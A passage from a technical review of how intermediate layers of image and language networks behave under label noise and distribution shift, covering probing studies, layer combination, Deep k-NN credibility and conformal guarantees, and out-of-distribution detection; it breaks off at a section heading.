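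Capacity for the mislabelled images was calculated twice, once with the images sorted by original class and once by assigned label. When the network was most accurate on new images, capacity increased with depth for the original classes and was close to the minimum for the assigned labels. By the end of training, the early layers had barely changed, but in the last layers capacity had risen sharply for the assigned labels and fallen for the original classes.

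They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer, with the three fully connected layers after it unchanged, brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of the best value that early stopping could have achieved.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why memorisation starts late in training. Images with correct labels share features with others of their class, so their contributions to each weight update add up. Early in training, the contributions of images with random labels largely cancel out. The same averaging protects a neighbour vote from wrong labels. It stops protecting the network once the network has learned the shared features and the remaining errors come mostly from wrong labels.

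In *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise for 4,000 passes through the training data and compared each layer with itself at different points in training. The first layer stayed very similar to its random starting state, and the deeper layers changed most. The full network's test error fell, rose and then fell again, and only linear probes at the deeper layers showed the same pattern. The layer comparison used CKA, which responds mainly to large-scale structure, so it could miss small changes in which images are neighbours.

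### Evidence that memorisation is spread out

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) challenge this view in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Resetting the final layers to an earlier state had little effect on how many mislabelled images still received their wrong label. The layers that mattered most for these images differed between networks and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

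A stricter test on ResNet-9 reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer's new weights were trained without those images.

They then looked for the smallest set of neurons or filters whose removal would change the network's answer for one image. About five were often enough for a memorised image, far fewer than for a correctly labelled one, and these neurons or filters were scattered over many layers. They also changed the training method so that a chosen set of neurons would do the memorising. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 from 99% to 3%, with only a small effect on the correctly labelled images.

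The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Stephenson and colleagues' resetting experiment measured accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues measured whether the network still gave mislabelled training images their assigned labels. A network could become more accurate on new images and still remember those wrong labels. The studies also used very different amounts of label noise.

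k-NN and manifold capacity show at which layer mislabelled images end up among images with their assigned label, while resetting and retraining show which weights are necessary for that to happen. Early layers could make a small change to a mislabelled image's representation that hardly affects which images are nearest to it, and later layers could enlarge that change until the k-NN vote switches. The probes would then show a sudden switch in the late layers even though the early ones had contributed to it.

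### Memorisation in language tasks

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) found gradual changes of this kind in language models. They took four pretrained 12-layer models, including BERT and OPT, and trained them further on 12 text classification tasks. They had changed 15% of each task's training labels to a different class.

The researchers looked for memorisation with four methods: retraining layers on correctly labelled examples, swapping in layers from a model trained on the original labels, measuring which layers would have to change most to forget the wrong labels, and training probes to recognise mislabelled examples. To check the methods, they first forced memorisation into two known layers. Swapping and retraining almost always identified these layers, while the other two methods ranked a correct layer first only just over 60% of the time. A probe's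 accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of where memorisation happens than the effect of swapping or retraining layers.

No single layer was responsible for the memorisation, and changing one layer usually undid less than 15% of it. In the two OPT examples described in detail, undoing it completely required changing 7 to 10 layers. Overall, the early layers mattered more than the late ones, the opposite of what Stephenson and colleagues found for images.

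To see how this happens, they drew a line between the average representations of two classes at each layer and measured where the mislabelled examples fell on it. These examples moved gradually from their original class towards their assigned one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the first six layers stopped this movement in every task, but replacing the last six did so in only a few.

Mislabelled examples came closer to their assigned class in late layers when the task was sorting questions or news by topic, and in early layers when it was judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across tasks and models, the change tended to come later when accuracy on new examples was higher (correlation 0.70). Image classifiers with good test accuracy may memorise late for the same reason, although the language models also differ from the image networks in architecture and in having been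 trained on other text first.

A neighbour vote can recover a mislabelled example's original class only at layers where the example still lies near that class. On the topic tasks, many layers meet this condition. On the sentence task, mislabelled examples move closer to the wrong class in the early layers, before the model has clearly separated the two classes, so a vote may not work well at any layer.

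## Data unlike the training data

People often use a trained network on data unlike its training data, such as drawings or blurred photographs, or reuse its representations for a task with different classes. Under such distribution shift, the last layers often work less well than earlier ones.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing two probes, usually linear, one at a middle layer and one at the last. The task is usually one the network was not trained for. A network trained to name everyday objects has no outputs for different models of aircraft, so it gives no answer that a middle layer could correct. These studies are therefore evidence about which representation suits a task better on average, not about which inputs the network gets wrong. If the last-layer probe is right on 80% of inputs and the middle-layer probe on 84%, exactly one of them could be right on anywhere from 4% to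 36% of inputs.

### The same classes in unfamiliar images

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) kept each network's original task and changed only the data. They fitted a linear probe to each layer of publicly available networks, mostly ResNets and vision transformers, and compared the results with those of the probe at the last hidden layer.

Uselis and Oh use nine datasets, some of which contain small groups that break a pattern in the training data. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so land birds on water are a minority. For such datasets, they report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. The table gives results for classifiers fitted only to the original training data.

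| Dataset | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (portraits) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (portraits) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The network's own output did worse than both classifiers on all three datasets. However, worst-group accuracy leaves out the larger groups, and an earlier layer may be no better on those.

Other kinds of shift produced smaller gains. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the best earlier layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the last hidden layer. The gain was about 2 points for silhouettes and for images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. It was less than one point for two other variants of ImageNet.

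Uselis and Oh call this setting "zero-shot" because they trained the classifiers without shifted data, but they used labelled shifted images to choose the layer. For the damaged CIFAR-10 images, they chose the layer using half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half. This split keeps the final test fair, but a user would also need some labelled examples of the new data to choose a layer.

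They also fitted the classifiers to shifted data. When they used all the available shifted images, the best earlier layer in ResNets beat the last hidden layer by 16.8 points on coloured handwritten digits, 6.3 on damaged CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on damaged CIFAR-100 images. In vision transformers, the differences on the same datasets were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. These are oracle gains, meaning the best layer was chosen from the test results, because fitting left no other shifted images to choose it with.

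On Waterbirds, linear classifiers fitted to shifted data reached 93.9% at the last hidden layer and 94.0% one layer earlier. Those fitted only to the original data reached 79.4% and 86.7%. The last hidden layer therefore still contained the information a linear classifier needed, but classifiers fitted to the original data relied on the wrong features. On the coloured digits, the large gap between layers remained even with plenty of shifted data, so the last hidden layer there had lost information that a linear classifier could use.

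Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers are less sensitive to the shift. For each group of images, such as blond men in CelebA, they calculated

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|,

where D is the mean squared distance between pairs of representations. If D is 10 among the training images and 13 between training and test images, the sensitivity is 0.3. For minority groups in the two portrait datasets, it was low in earlier layers and much higher in the last hidden layer.

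But both sets of images come from the same group, so a high score means that the network represents new blond men differently from those it trained on. Memorising the few training examples would also have this effect, and Uselis and Oh mention it as a possible cause. Part of the advantage of earlier layers here may therefore come from memorisation, as in networks trained on wrong labels.

### Language models on new tasks

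In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. The tasks include classifying texts, clustering them and ranking them by relevance, and each uses one vector per text. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next word; Mamba, which does the same with a different architecture; and BERT, which fills in hidden words.

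In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. These are again oracle gains, since the task scores determined the best layer. Clustering and ranking depend on distances between texts, so this benchmark is closer to k-NN probing than a purely linear test is.

To explain the result, Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the representations spread over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the entropy is

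S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is 0.69 when two directions have equal shares and 0.06 when the shares are 99% and 1%. Measured across the words of a single text, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers of models that predict the next word. Skean and colleagues argue that middle layers discard low-level noise but keep enough information for other tasks. However, a sharp drop cannot be essential for middle layers to do better, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last one even though its entropy changed much less.

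In image models, accuracy instead rose towards the last layers, except in AIM, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers concluded that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or images.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, object that these image tests used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 other datasets. This model was trained on labelled images, not to predict images piece by piece, but its last layers still did worse than its middle ones on the data least like its training data. The training objective alone therefore cannot explain when middle layers classify better.

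### Positions within a transformer block

Later in 2026, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended the work to 15 vision models and nine language models. They probed eight positions inside each layer, which in a transformer is also called a block. A block processes its tokens in this order:

1. It normalises each token's vector, which evens out differences in length.
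2. Attention mixes in information from other tokens.
3. The block adds the result to its original input.
4. It normalises the vectors again.
5. A weighted sum expands each vector, often to four times as many numbers.
6. An activation function, similar to a ReLU, changes each number separately.
7. Another weighted sum shrinks the vector to its original size.
8. The block adds this to the result of step 3, which gives the block output.

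Most studies probe only the block output. Odonnat and colleagues took the output of the last block as their baseline and defined three oracle gains:

- **layer gain**: the best block output at any layer, minus the baseline;
- **position gain**: the best position in the last layer, minus the baseline;
- **joint gain**: the best combination of layer and position, minus the baseline.

The 15 vision models belong to four families and have 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the patch tokens, standardised every coordinate, and then fitted logistic regression to each model's representations on 18 datasets. This gave 270 model-dataset pairs and almost 90,000 probes.

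The joint gain reached about 10 points in some pairs. Position gains were generally larger than layer gains. The activation in step 6 was the best position in 64.8% of pairs, while the block output was best in only 5.9%. The table shows average accuracy over the 18 datasets for the 307-million-parameter model in each family.

| Family | Last block output | Last activation | Best layer and position |
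|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | +2.3 | +4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | +0.7 | +1.8 |

A user could always probe the last activation instead of searching for the best layer. On average across all pairs, this recovered 41.9% of the joint gain. Probing the block output at its best layer recovered 31.9%, even though that layer was chosen using test results. Probing the activation at its best layer recovered 78.1%.

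The fixed rule improved accuracy in 63.7% of pairs, but it lowered the smallest ViT's average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%. Activations from that model's middle layers often gave better accuracy than the baseline, so the choice of layer mattered there as well.

The number of coordinates cannot fully explain the activation's success. The activation has more coordinates than the block output, but step 5 has as many as the activation, and a probe there did slightly worse than the baseline in all four models. The activation function could still help linear probes in general, because it gives them combinations of the features that they could not form themselves. A k-NN probe may not benefit in the same way, and the study did not test one.

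The joint gain is also slightly overstated, because in a model with 24 layers it comes from the highest of 192 test scores. Some test sets have only 2,000 images, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

### Harder datasets and damaged images

Odonnat and colleagues measured a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of the last block output over all models, and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.87 with joint gain. The four models in the table gained 0.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 to 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a dataset of simple drawings in 345 classes.

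Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. A model that is right on 99.6% of a dataset can gain at most 0.4 points, while one that is right on 60% can gain up to 40. The pattern is different if we measure the share of errors that the best position removes. For the ViT in the table, this share is 54% on EuroSAT (satellite images) and 7% on Quickdraw, although the gain in points is larger on Quickdraw.

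A dataset's difficulty is only a rough measure of its distance from the training data. EuroSAT's satellite images look very different from ordinary photographs, yet EuroSAT is among the easiest datasets, perhaps because it has only ten classes. Unfamiliar images, a large number of classes or classes that look alike may each make a dataset hard.

A more controlled test avoids most of these problems by keeping the classes and photographs the same. The researchers fitted probes to normal CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions of the test images damaged in five ways, at three levels of severity. As the damage became more severe, the joint gain grew and the best depth moved to earlier layers. The larger gain could again reflect more room to improve, but that would not explain why the best depth moved.

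This is good evidence that late layers work less well on damaged images. To use it, a user would need to know how severe the damage is. The best depth is also an average over a model's results, so it may not hold for every image.

Gains were smaller in model families that had processed more training data. Using the best position removed 15.7% of errors in ViT, which had processed about 0.25 trillion image tokens, and 7.6% in DINOv3, which had processed 3.9 trillion. If a model was trained on more kinds of images, fewer datasets may be unlike its training data. The cause is uncertain because there are only four families, which also differ in architecture and training method, and Odonnat and colleagues describe these findings as observational. They found no significant effect of model size.

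### Changing the layer or the position in language models

Odonnat and colleagues tested language models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They trained each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per class. The table shows the average accuracy when probing the last block's output, and the change in percentage points when probing elsewhere. "Normalised" is the output of step 4.

| Model | Last block output | Block output at 60% depth | Normalised at 60% depth | Best layer and position |
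|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

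Moving the probe to 60% depth while still probing the block output changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points, or about half a point on average. Probing the normalised vectors at the same depth gained 2.4 points on average. Depth still matters, because in every model the normalised vectors were more useful in the middle layers than in the last layer. But probing only block outputs would show a much smaller benefit from the middle layers.

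The researchers chose 60% after seeing the results, because it was the average of the best depths in these nine models. The rule recovered 86% of the joint gain, but it may do less well on new models and tasks.

The normalised vectors contain almost the same information as the vectors from step 3, so their advantage probably comes from scale. The probe averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text. If one token has the vector (100, 0) and another (0, 1), their average is (50, 0.5), which points almost exactly in the direction of the first token. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5). Normalising can also shrink a few very large coordinates, which would otherwise make a linear probe harder to fit from a handful of examples.

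The vision probes standardised their coordinates, but the procedure for the language probes includes no such step. Standardising the block output would show how much of the 2.4 points comes from scale. This matters even more for k-NN probes, which are sensitive to scale.

The scale of the coordinates may also help explain why Skean and colleagues found gains of up to 16 points. Clustering and ranking compare the vectors without rescaling them, whereas a trained probe can partly compensate for badly scaled coordinates. Their models were also different, so this is only one possibility.

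### What fine-tuning changes

Odonnat and colleagues also tested whether late layers are weaker because they did not learn the task. They probed the block output at each layer of the vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They then fine-tuned the model, continuing to train all its weights on the target dataset, and probed the layers again. They did this separately for four datasets, with three training runs for each.

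| Dataset | Accuracy of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise | 89.6% |

The researchers used the order of these accuracies as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the datasets were. Before fine-tuning, the last layers did well on Flowers102, but on the less familiar datasets accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily to the last layers on all four datasets.

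The architecture and the number of layers stayed the same, so they are not enough to make the last layers weak. The weakness depends on what the weights have learned. This is stronger evidence about cause than the correlation across datasets, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect.

In the first of their two studies, Odonnat and colleagues go further and identify distribution shift as the main cause. But fine-tuning both exposes the model to the unfamiliar images and trains it to separate exactly the classes that the probe will predict. Training on labels pushes the last layers towards neural collapse, with the images of each class close together, so we expect a probe there to do well. Continuing to train on the new images with the model's original objective could help separate the two effects.

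The result for Flowers102 suggests that unfamiliar images have an effect separate from that of a new task. The last layers did well on this dataset even before fine-tuning, although the model had not trained for that task. However, the original training set had about 21,000 classes, so the model may already have learned to tell many flowers apart.

### Why late layers can be weaker

The most common explanation is that late layers specialise in the original task. In a language model, the last layers have to predict the next word. After "The acting was poor, but I loved the", that word may be "music" or "ending", while the new task might be to judge whether the review is positive. The middle layers may represent the overall opinion more clearly than the last ones.

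Specialisation fits the fine-tuning result, because changing the task also changes what the last layers specialise in. Neighbour-based probes offer some support too. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* used the 100 nearest training images to make each prediction, and accuracy usually peaked after removing one or two of five stages. The peak stayed in about the same place when the researchers trained the networks together with this new classifier. However, the results for the full training set come from a single run.

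Compression may also explain why a middle layer can classify data unlike the training data better than the whole network does. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that image networks much larger than their task requires split into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, build representations that already separate the classes. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, mostly compress these representations and add little to the final accuracy. The tunnel also makes the network worse on data unlike its training data.

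Compression that is harmless for the original task can hurt performance on another. A network that only has to distinguish dogs from cats can map all dogs to nearly the same point. It still classifies them correctly, but neither a later layer nor a new probe can then distinguish a poodle from a terrier.

The two explanations overlap, since discarding details is one way to specialise. But fitting a new classifier to enough shifted data should close the gap if a late layer has only rearranged its information, and not if the layer has discarded it. The gap closed on Waterbirds and remained on the coloured digits, so both processes seem to occur, in different networks and datasets.

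Compression is not always a disadvantage. Skean and colleagues found that the middle layers of language models were both the most compressed and the most useful. However, they measured the spread of words within one text, while the tunnel effect concerns differences between inputs. Compression hurts performance on a new task when the layer discards details that the task needs.

The probe's position within a block affects the size of the gap more than whether there is one. In language models, moving the probe from the block output to the normalised vectors made a larger difference than moving it from the last layer to 60% depth. Part of the last layer's apparent weakness may therefore come from a poor choice of probe position, but middle layers still had an advantage when the researchers compared the same position at different depths.

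### Combining layers

Since the best layer varies between tasks, some researchers let a classifier use several at once. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) take two vectors from every layer of a vision transformer, the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens. A small attention module learns how much weight to give each vector, sums the weighted vectors and passes the result to a linear classifier. The transformer's own weights stay fixed.

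On 20 datasets, the module was on average 5.54 points more accurate than a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token. The gains were largest for images unlike the original training data. The module relied mostly on late layers for ordinary photographs and more on middle layers for specialised images. Fitting a linear classifier to the joined vectors from many layers gave unstable results.

The 5.54 points come from more than adding layers. The new method also uses the patch tokens and a more flexible classifier, both of which could help even if it used only the last layer.

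Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, select three or four layers instead of using all of them. Their method works as follows:

1. Use a fifth of the labelled training data to fit a simple linear model to each layer. Choose the layer with the best score, which rewards accurate predictions and an even spread of the representations.
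2. For every other layer, remove the part that the chosen layer already accounts for, and measure how well the rest predicts the remaining errors.
3. Add the layer with the best score, which also penalises overlap with the layers already chosen. Repeat until there are three or four.
4. Join the chosen representations into one vector and train a linear classifier on it.

The table shows results for a small DINOv2 model on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs.

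| Representation | Model's weights fixed | Model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 49.4% | 76.8% |
| Learned weighted average of all layers | 49.6% | 78.0% |
| Last three layers joined | 50.1% | 79.3% |
| Three selected layers joined | 60.1% | 82.7% |

Fine-tuning reduced the middle layer's advantage over the last layer from 10.7 to 5.9 points, as we would expect if fine-tuning adapts the late layers to the new task. About 0.8 points of the remaining advantage come from an extra training term that keeps the classes spread out.

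In a separate test with fixed weights, the last layer scored slightly higher than the selected layers in a few cases. In DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the last layer scored 98.6% on Mini-ImageNet and 93.7% on Stanford Dogs, compared with 98.4% and 93.5% for the selected layers. Both datasets use photographs from ImageNet, so there was little to gain from using earlier layers.

The benefit was much larger in some models trained on other kinds of data. In Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, selecting four layers raised accuracy at detecting fake speech from 90.9% to 98.8% and at recognising emotions from 37.8% to 69.1%. The method chose the first four layers for fake speech and middle layers for emotions. It didn't use test labels to choose them, so a user with labelled training examples could do the same.

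The method of selection may matter less than including some earlier layers. Batra and colleagues compared several choices of layers in ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, for sorting requests to a digital assistant by topic. The last layer alone classified 78.1% of requests correctly, and joining the last four layers raised this only to 79.2%. Four randomly chosen layers reached 93.9%, and the four that the method selected reached 94.5%.

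## Deciding without the true label when to trust a middle layer

Suppose a network classifies an unlabelled photograph as an aeroplane, but most of the photograph's nearest neighbours at a middle layer are birds. A user can see that the middle layer and the network's output disagree, but not which one is right. Training a new classifier on several layers avoids the choice but requires labelled examples.

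If the user knows only how accurate each classifier is, the more accurate one is the better choice. In the earlier example, where the network has 80% accuracy and a middle-layer probe has 76%, the network is right in at least nine disagreements for every five in which the probe is right. A useful rule must find disagreements in which the middle layer is right more often than the network, and it must do so without labels, unlike the selection behind the 98% result.

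### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the neighbours at every layer to make a prediction and to measure how well the training data support it. Their method, DkNN, works as follows:

1. Build a bank of labelled training representations for each layer, as for k-NN probes.
2. Set aside n labelled images that the network did not train on, called the calibration set.
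3. Find the k nearest training images to the new image at each layer.
4. For each candidate class, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of the new image with that class.
5. Calculate the nonconformity of each calibration image with its true class.
6. For each candidate class, find the share of calibration images with a nonconformity at least as high as the new image's. This share is the p-value of the class.
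7. Predict the class with the highest p-value.

If x is the new image and j a candidate class, the two quantities are

α(x, j) = Σ (number of the k nearest neighbours at layer l with a label other than j), summed over all layers l,

pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration images with nonconformity ≥ α(x, j)) / n.

The highest p-value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

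In the earlier example, the photograph of a bird in flight had ten neighbours at each of three hidden layers. Suppose the calibration set has 20 images.

| Class | Votes at h₁, h₂ and h₃ | Neighbours with other labels | Calibration images with at least as many | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 5 + 4 + 8 = 17 | 13 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Bird | 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Ship | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

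The prediction is "aeroplane", with a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.15. Confidence is high because the other two classes fit even worse. Credibility is low because only 15% of the calibration images had at least this many neighbours with labels different from their true class.

The low credibility is a good reason to doubt the answer. But DkNN still makes the same mistake as the network, even though h₂ favoured "bird". DkNN adds up the votes from all layers, so a large majority at a late layer outweighs a narrow one at a middle layer.

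### Accuracy and credibility in the original tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on three convolutional networks, with 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration images.

| Dataset | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The net gain on house numbers is about 75 of roughly 25,000 test images, so voting across all layers is about as accurate as the network's own output on ordinary images.

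They also gave two of the networks images unlike their training data. The table shows DkNN's average credibility and the average probability that the softmax gave to its top class.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
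| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel summarise these results as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for the network. The 10% figure is correct only for the network trained on digits.

The comparison also favours DkNN because credibility is lower than softmax confidence on familiar images too. The softmax gave nearly all ordinary test images a confidence above 0.8. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) later reimplemented DkNN and reported an average credibility of 0.66 for ordinary digits. A fairer test would set each measure's threshold to reject the same share of familiar images, then compare how many unfamiliar images each rejects.

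High credibility can also help reveal labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. Some of these images were mislabelled, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9.

### What calibration guarantees

DkNN's p-values come from conformal prediction, a general method for turning any measure of nonconformity into a set of plausible classes. The standard version counts the new image along with the calibration images:

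p̃ⱼ(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with nonconformity ≥ α(x, j)) / (n + 1).

To allow an error rate of ε, the user keeps every class j with p̃ⱼ(x) > ε. The resulting set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − ε.

This is because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its nonconformity with its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. So it is among the highest 5%, for example, at most 5% of the time. As *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) points out, this holds for any measure of nonconformity. A poor measure just produces larger sets.

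For the bird in flight, the corrected p-values are 4/21 ≈ 0.19 for "aeroplane", 2/21 ≈ 0.095 for "bird" and 1/21 ≈ 0.048 for "ship". The set for an error rate of 10% contains only "aeroplane", which is wrong. The set for 5% contains "aeroplane" and "bird". The second set could be more useful than a single answer because it excludes "ship" and leaves the user two classes to check.

*DANCE* (2026) applies the same idea to a simpler nearest-neighbour rule, which lists every label that appears among the nearest neighbours. The calibration images determine how many neighbours to include. With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, the user finds how many neighbours each image needs before its true label appears, and takes the 90th smallest of these numbers.

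The guarantee covers the average over all inputs, not each kind of input. If 10% of images are hard, a method could meet a 90% guarantee by including the true class for every easy image and for none of the hard ones. The images that a middle layer classifies correctly but later layers get wrong could all be among the hard ones. The guarantee also does not apply to the single class that DkNN predicts, and a p-value of 0.05 for "bird" does not mean a 5% chance that the image shows a bird.

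The guarantee does not hold when new inputs come from a different source than the calibration images. DkNN's low credibility on rotated digits is therefore an experimental result, and another kind of unfamiliar image might get high credibility. DkNN counts labels and ignores distances, so an image far from all the training data could still have neighbours that all share one label. The guarantee also does not hold if the network was trained on the calibration images, because their neighbours would then support their labels unusually well.

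### Inputs altered to deceive the network

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on images altered slightly, in three ways, to make the original networks misclassify them. Depending on the dataset and the type of change, the networks classified 0.7% to 27% of these images correctly, and DkNN classified 14% to 94% correctly. At the first layers, many of an image's neighbours still belonged to its original class. In this case, earlier layers correct the final answer without the user needing the true label.

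The advantage depends on the attacker not targeting DkNN. Sitawarin and Wagner found that an attacker who knows the network, its training data and the neighbour rule can make small changes to images that cause DkNN to misclassify them also. Many of the altered digits had low credibility, but rejecting every image with credibility below 0.1 still missed a large share of the altered digits.

That threshold also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, counting rejected images as errors. A loss of this size is expected because an image's credibility is at least as high as the p-value of its true class, so a threshold of 0.1 should reject up to about 10% of familiar images. The user therefore knows roughly the limit on false alarms in advance, but not how many bad inputs the threshold will catch. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a better warning than the softmax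 score.

### Neighbour votes on text

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber applied DkNN to six text classification tasks in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018). On five tasks, they used both a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads text word by word, and replacing the softmax with DkNN changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On the sixth, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 81.2% with the softmax and 81.0% with DkNN.

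They mainly wanted to know which words a prediction depends on. They removed one word at a time and measured how much the share of neighbours supporting the predicted class fell. In film reviews averaging 20 words, this method highlighted 3.7 words on average, compared with 5.8 when they measured the fall in softmax confidence instead.

The neighbour method also handled context better than softmax confidence did. The researchers put "terribly" before words such as "impressive" in 66 positive reviews and ranked the words from most negative (rank 1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 with softmax confidence and 7.9 with neighbour votes.

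Calibrating the votes did not improve these results. This is unsurprising, because calibration turns each count into a p-value, which can create ties between words but cannot otherwise change their ranking.

A user might also settle a disagreement between layers by looking at the neighbours. In one of Papernot and McDaniel's examples, a network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The nearest training images of that class, at the last hidden layer, showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket". A user can learn from such neighbours that an answer depends on the wrong detail. But Wallace and colleagues did not find the neighbours of film reviews or sentence pairs understandable to people, so this check may work less well for text.

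The 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes later work that used neighbour votes to adjust uncertain predictions and find mislabelled texts.

### Detecting unfamiliar images with several layers

Before choosing between layers, a user may want to know whether an image resembles the training data, because every layer gives a wrong answer if the image shows an object from none of the network's classes. A k-NN detector treats a large distance to the nearest training images as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

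In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar images on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Some of these images showed new classes, and others showed ImageNet classes with changes such as noise or blur. Using middle layers as well as the last one improved k-NN detection on average for both kinds.

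Their own method, SAID, trains a sparse autoencoder for each of several layers. This small network turns a representation into a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. SAID compares these features with their average for the predicted class and averages the similarity over the layers. On images of new classes, its average AUC was 92.4%, compared with 87.4% for k-NN on the last layer alone. SAID also needs less memory than k-NN, because it stores only one average per class and layer.

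The best layer for SAID differed between datasets. The last layer was best for photographs of unfamiliar objects (NINCO) and for drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R). Earlier layers were better for close-ups of textures and for noisy or blurred images. Karmacharya and colleagues did not test each layer separately with k-NN, so the best layers for k-NN may be different.

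A user doesn't know in advance which of the two kinds of unfamiliar image will appear. Karmacharya and colleagues found that giving every layer the same weight worked well for both. Some other weightings did better on one kind, but choosing them requires expert knowledge or examples of the unfamiliar images.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), however, found that a single middle layer gave at best small and inconsistent improvements over the last one in seven types of image model. This may be partly because the researchers applied each model's own output stage to its middle layers, although that stage fits only the last layer's representations. SAID and k-NN instead make a separate comparison at each layer.

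Combining layers also helped here, particularly in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. To choose the layers, the researchers calculated each combination's average confidence on unlabelled familiar images and picked the combination whose confidence values varied least, as measured by entropy. In one CLIP model, the share of unfamiliar images that were classified as familiar fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, averaged over four datasets, but it rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of them.

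This selection requires no labels or unfamiliar images, but low variation is only an indirect sign of a good detector. A score with the same value for every image would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also found that no combination of layers suited every dataset.

### Three rules for choosing a layer

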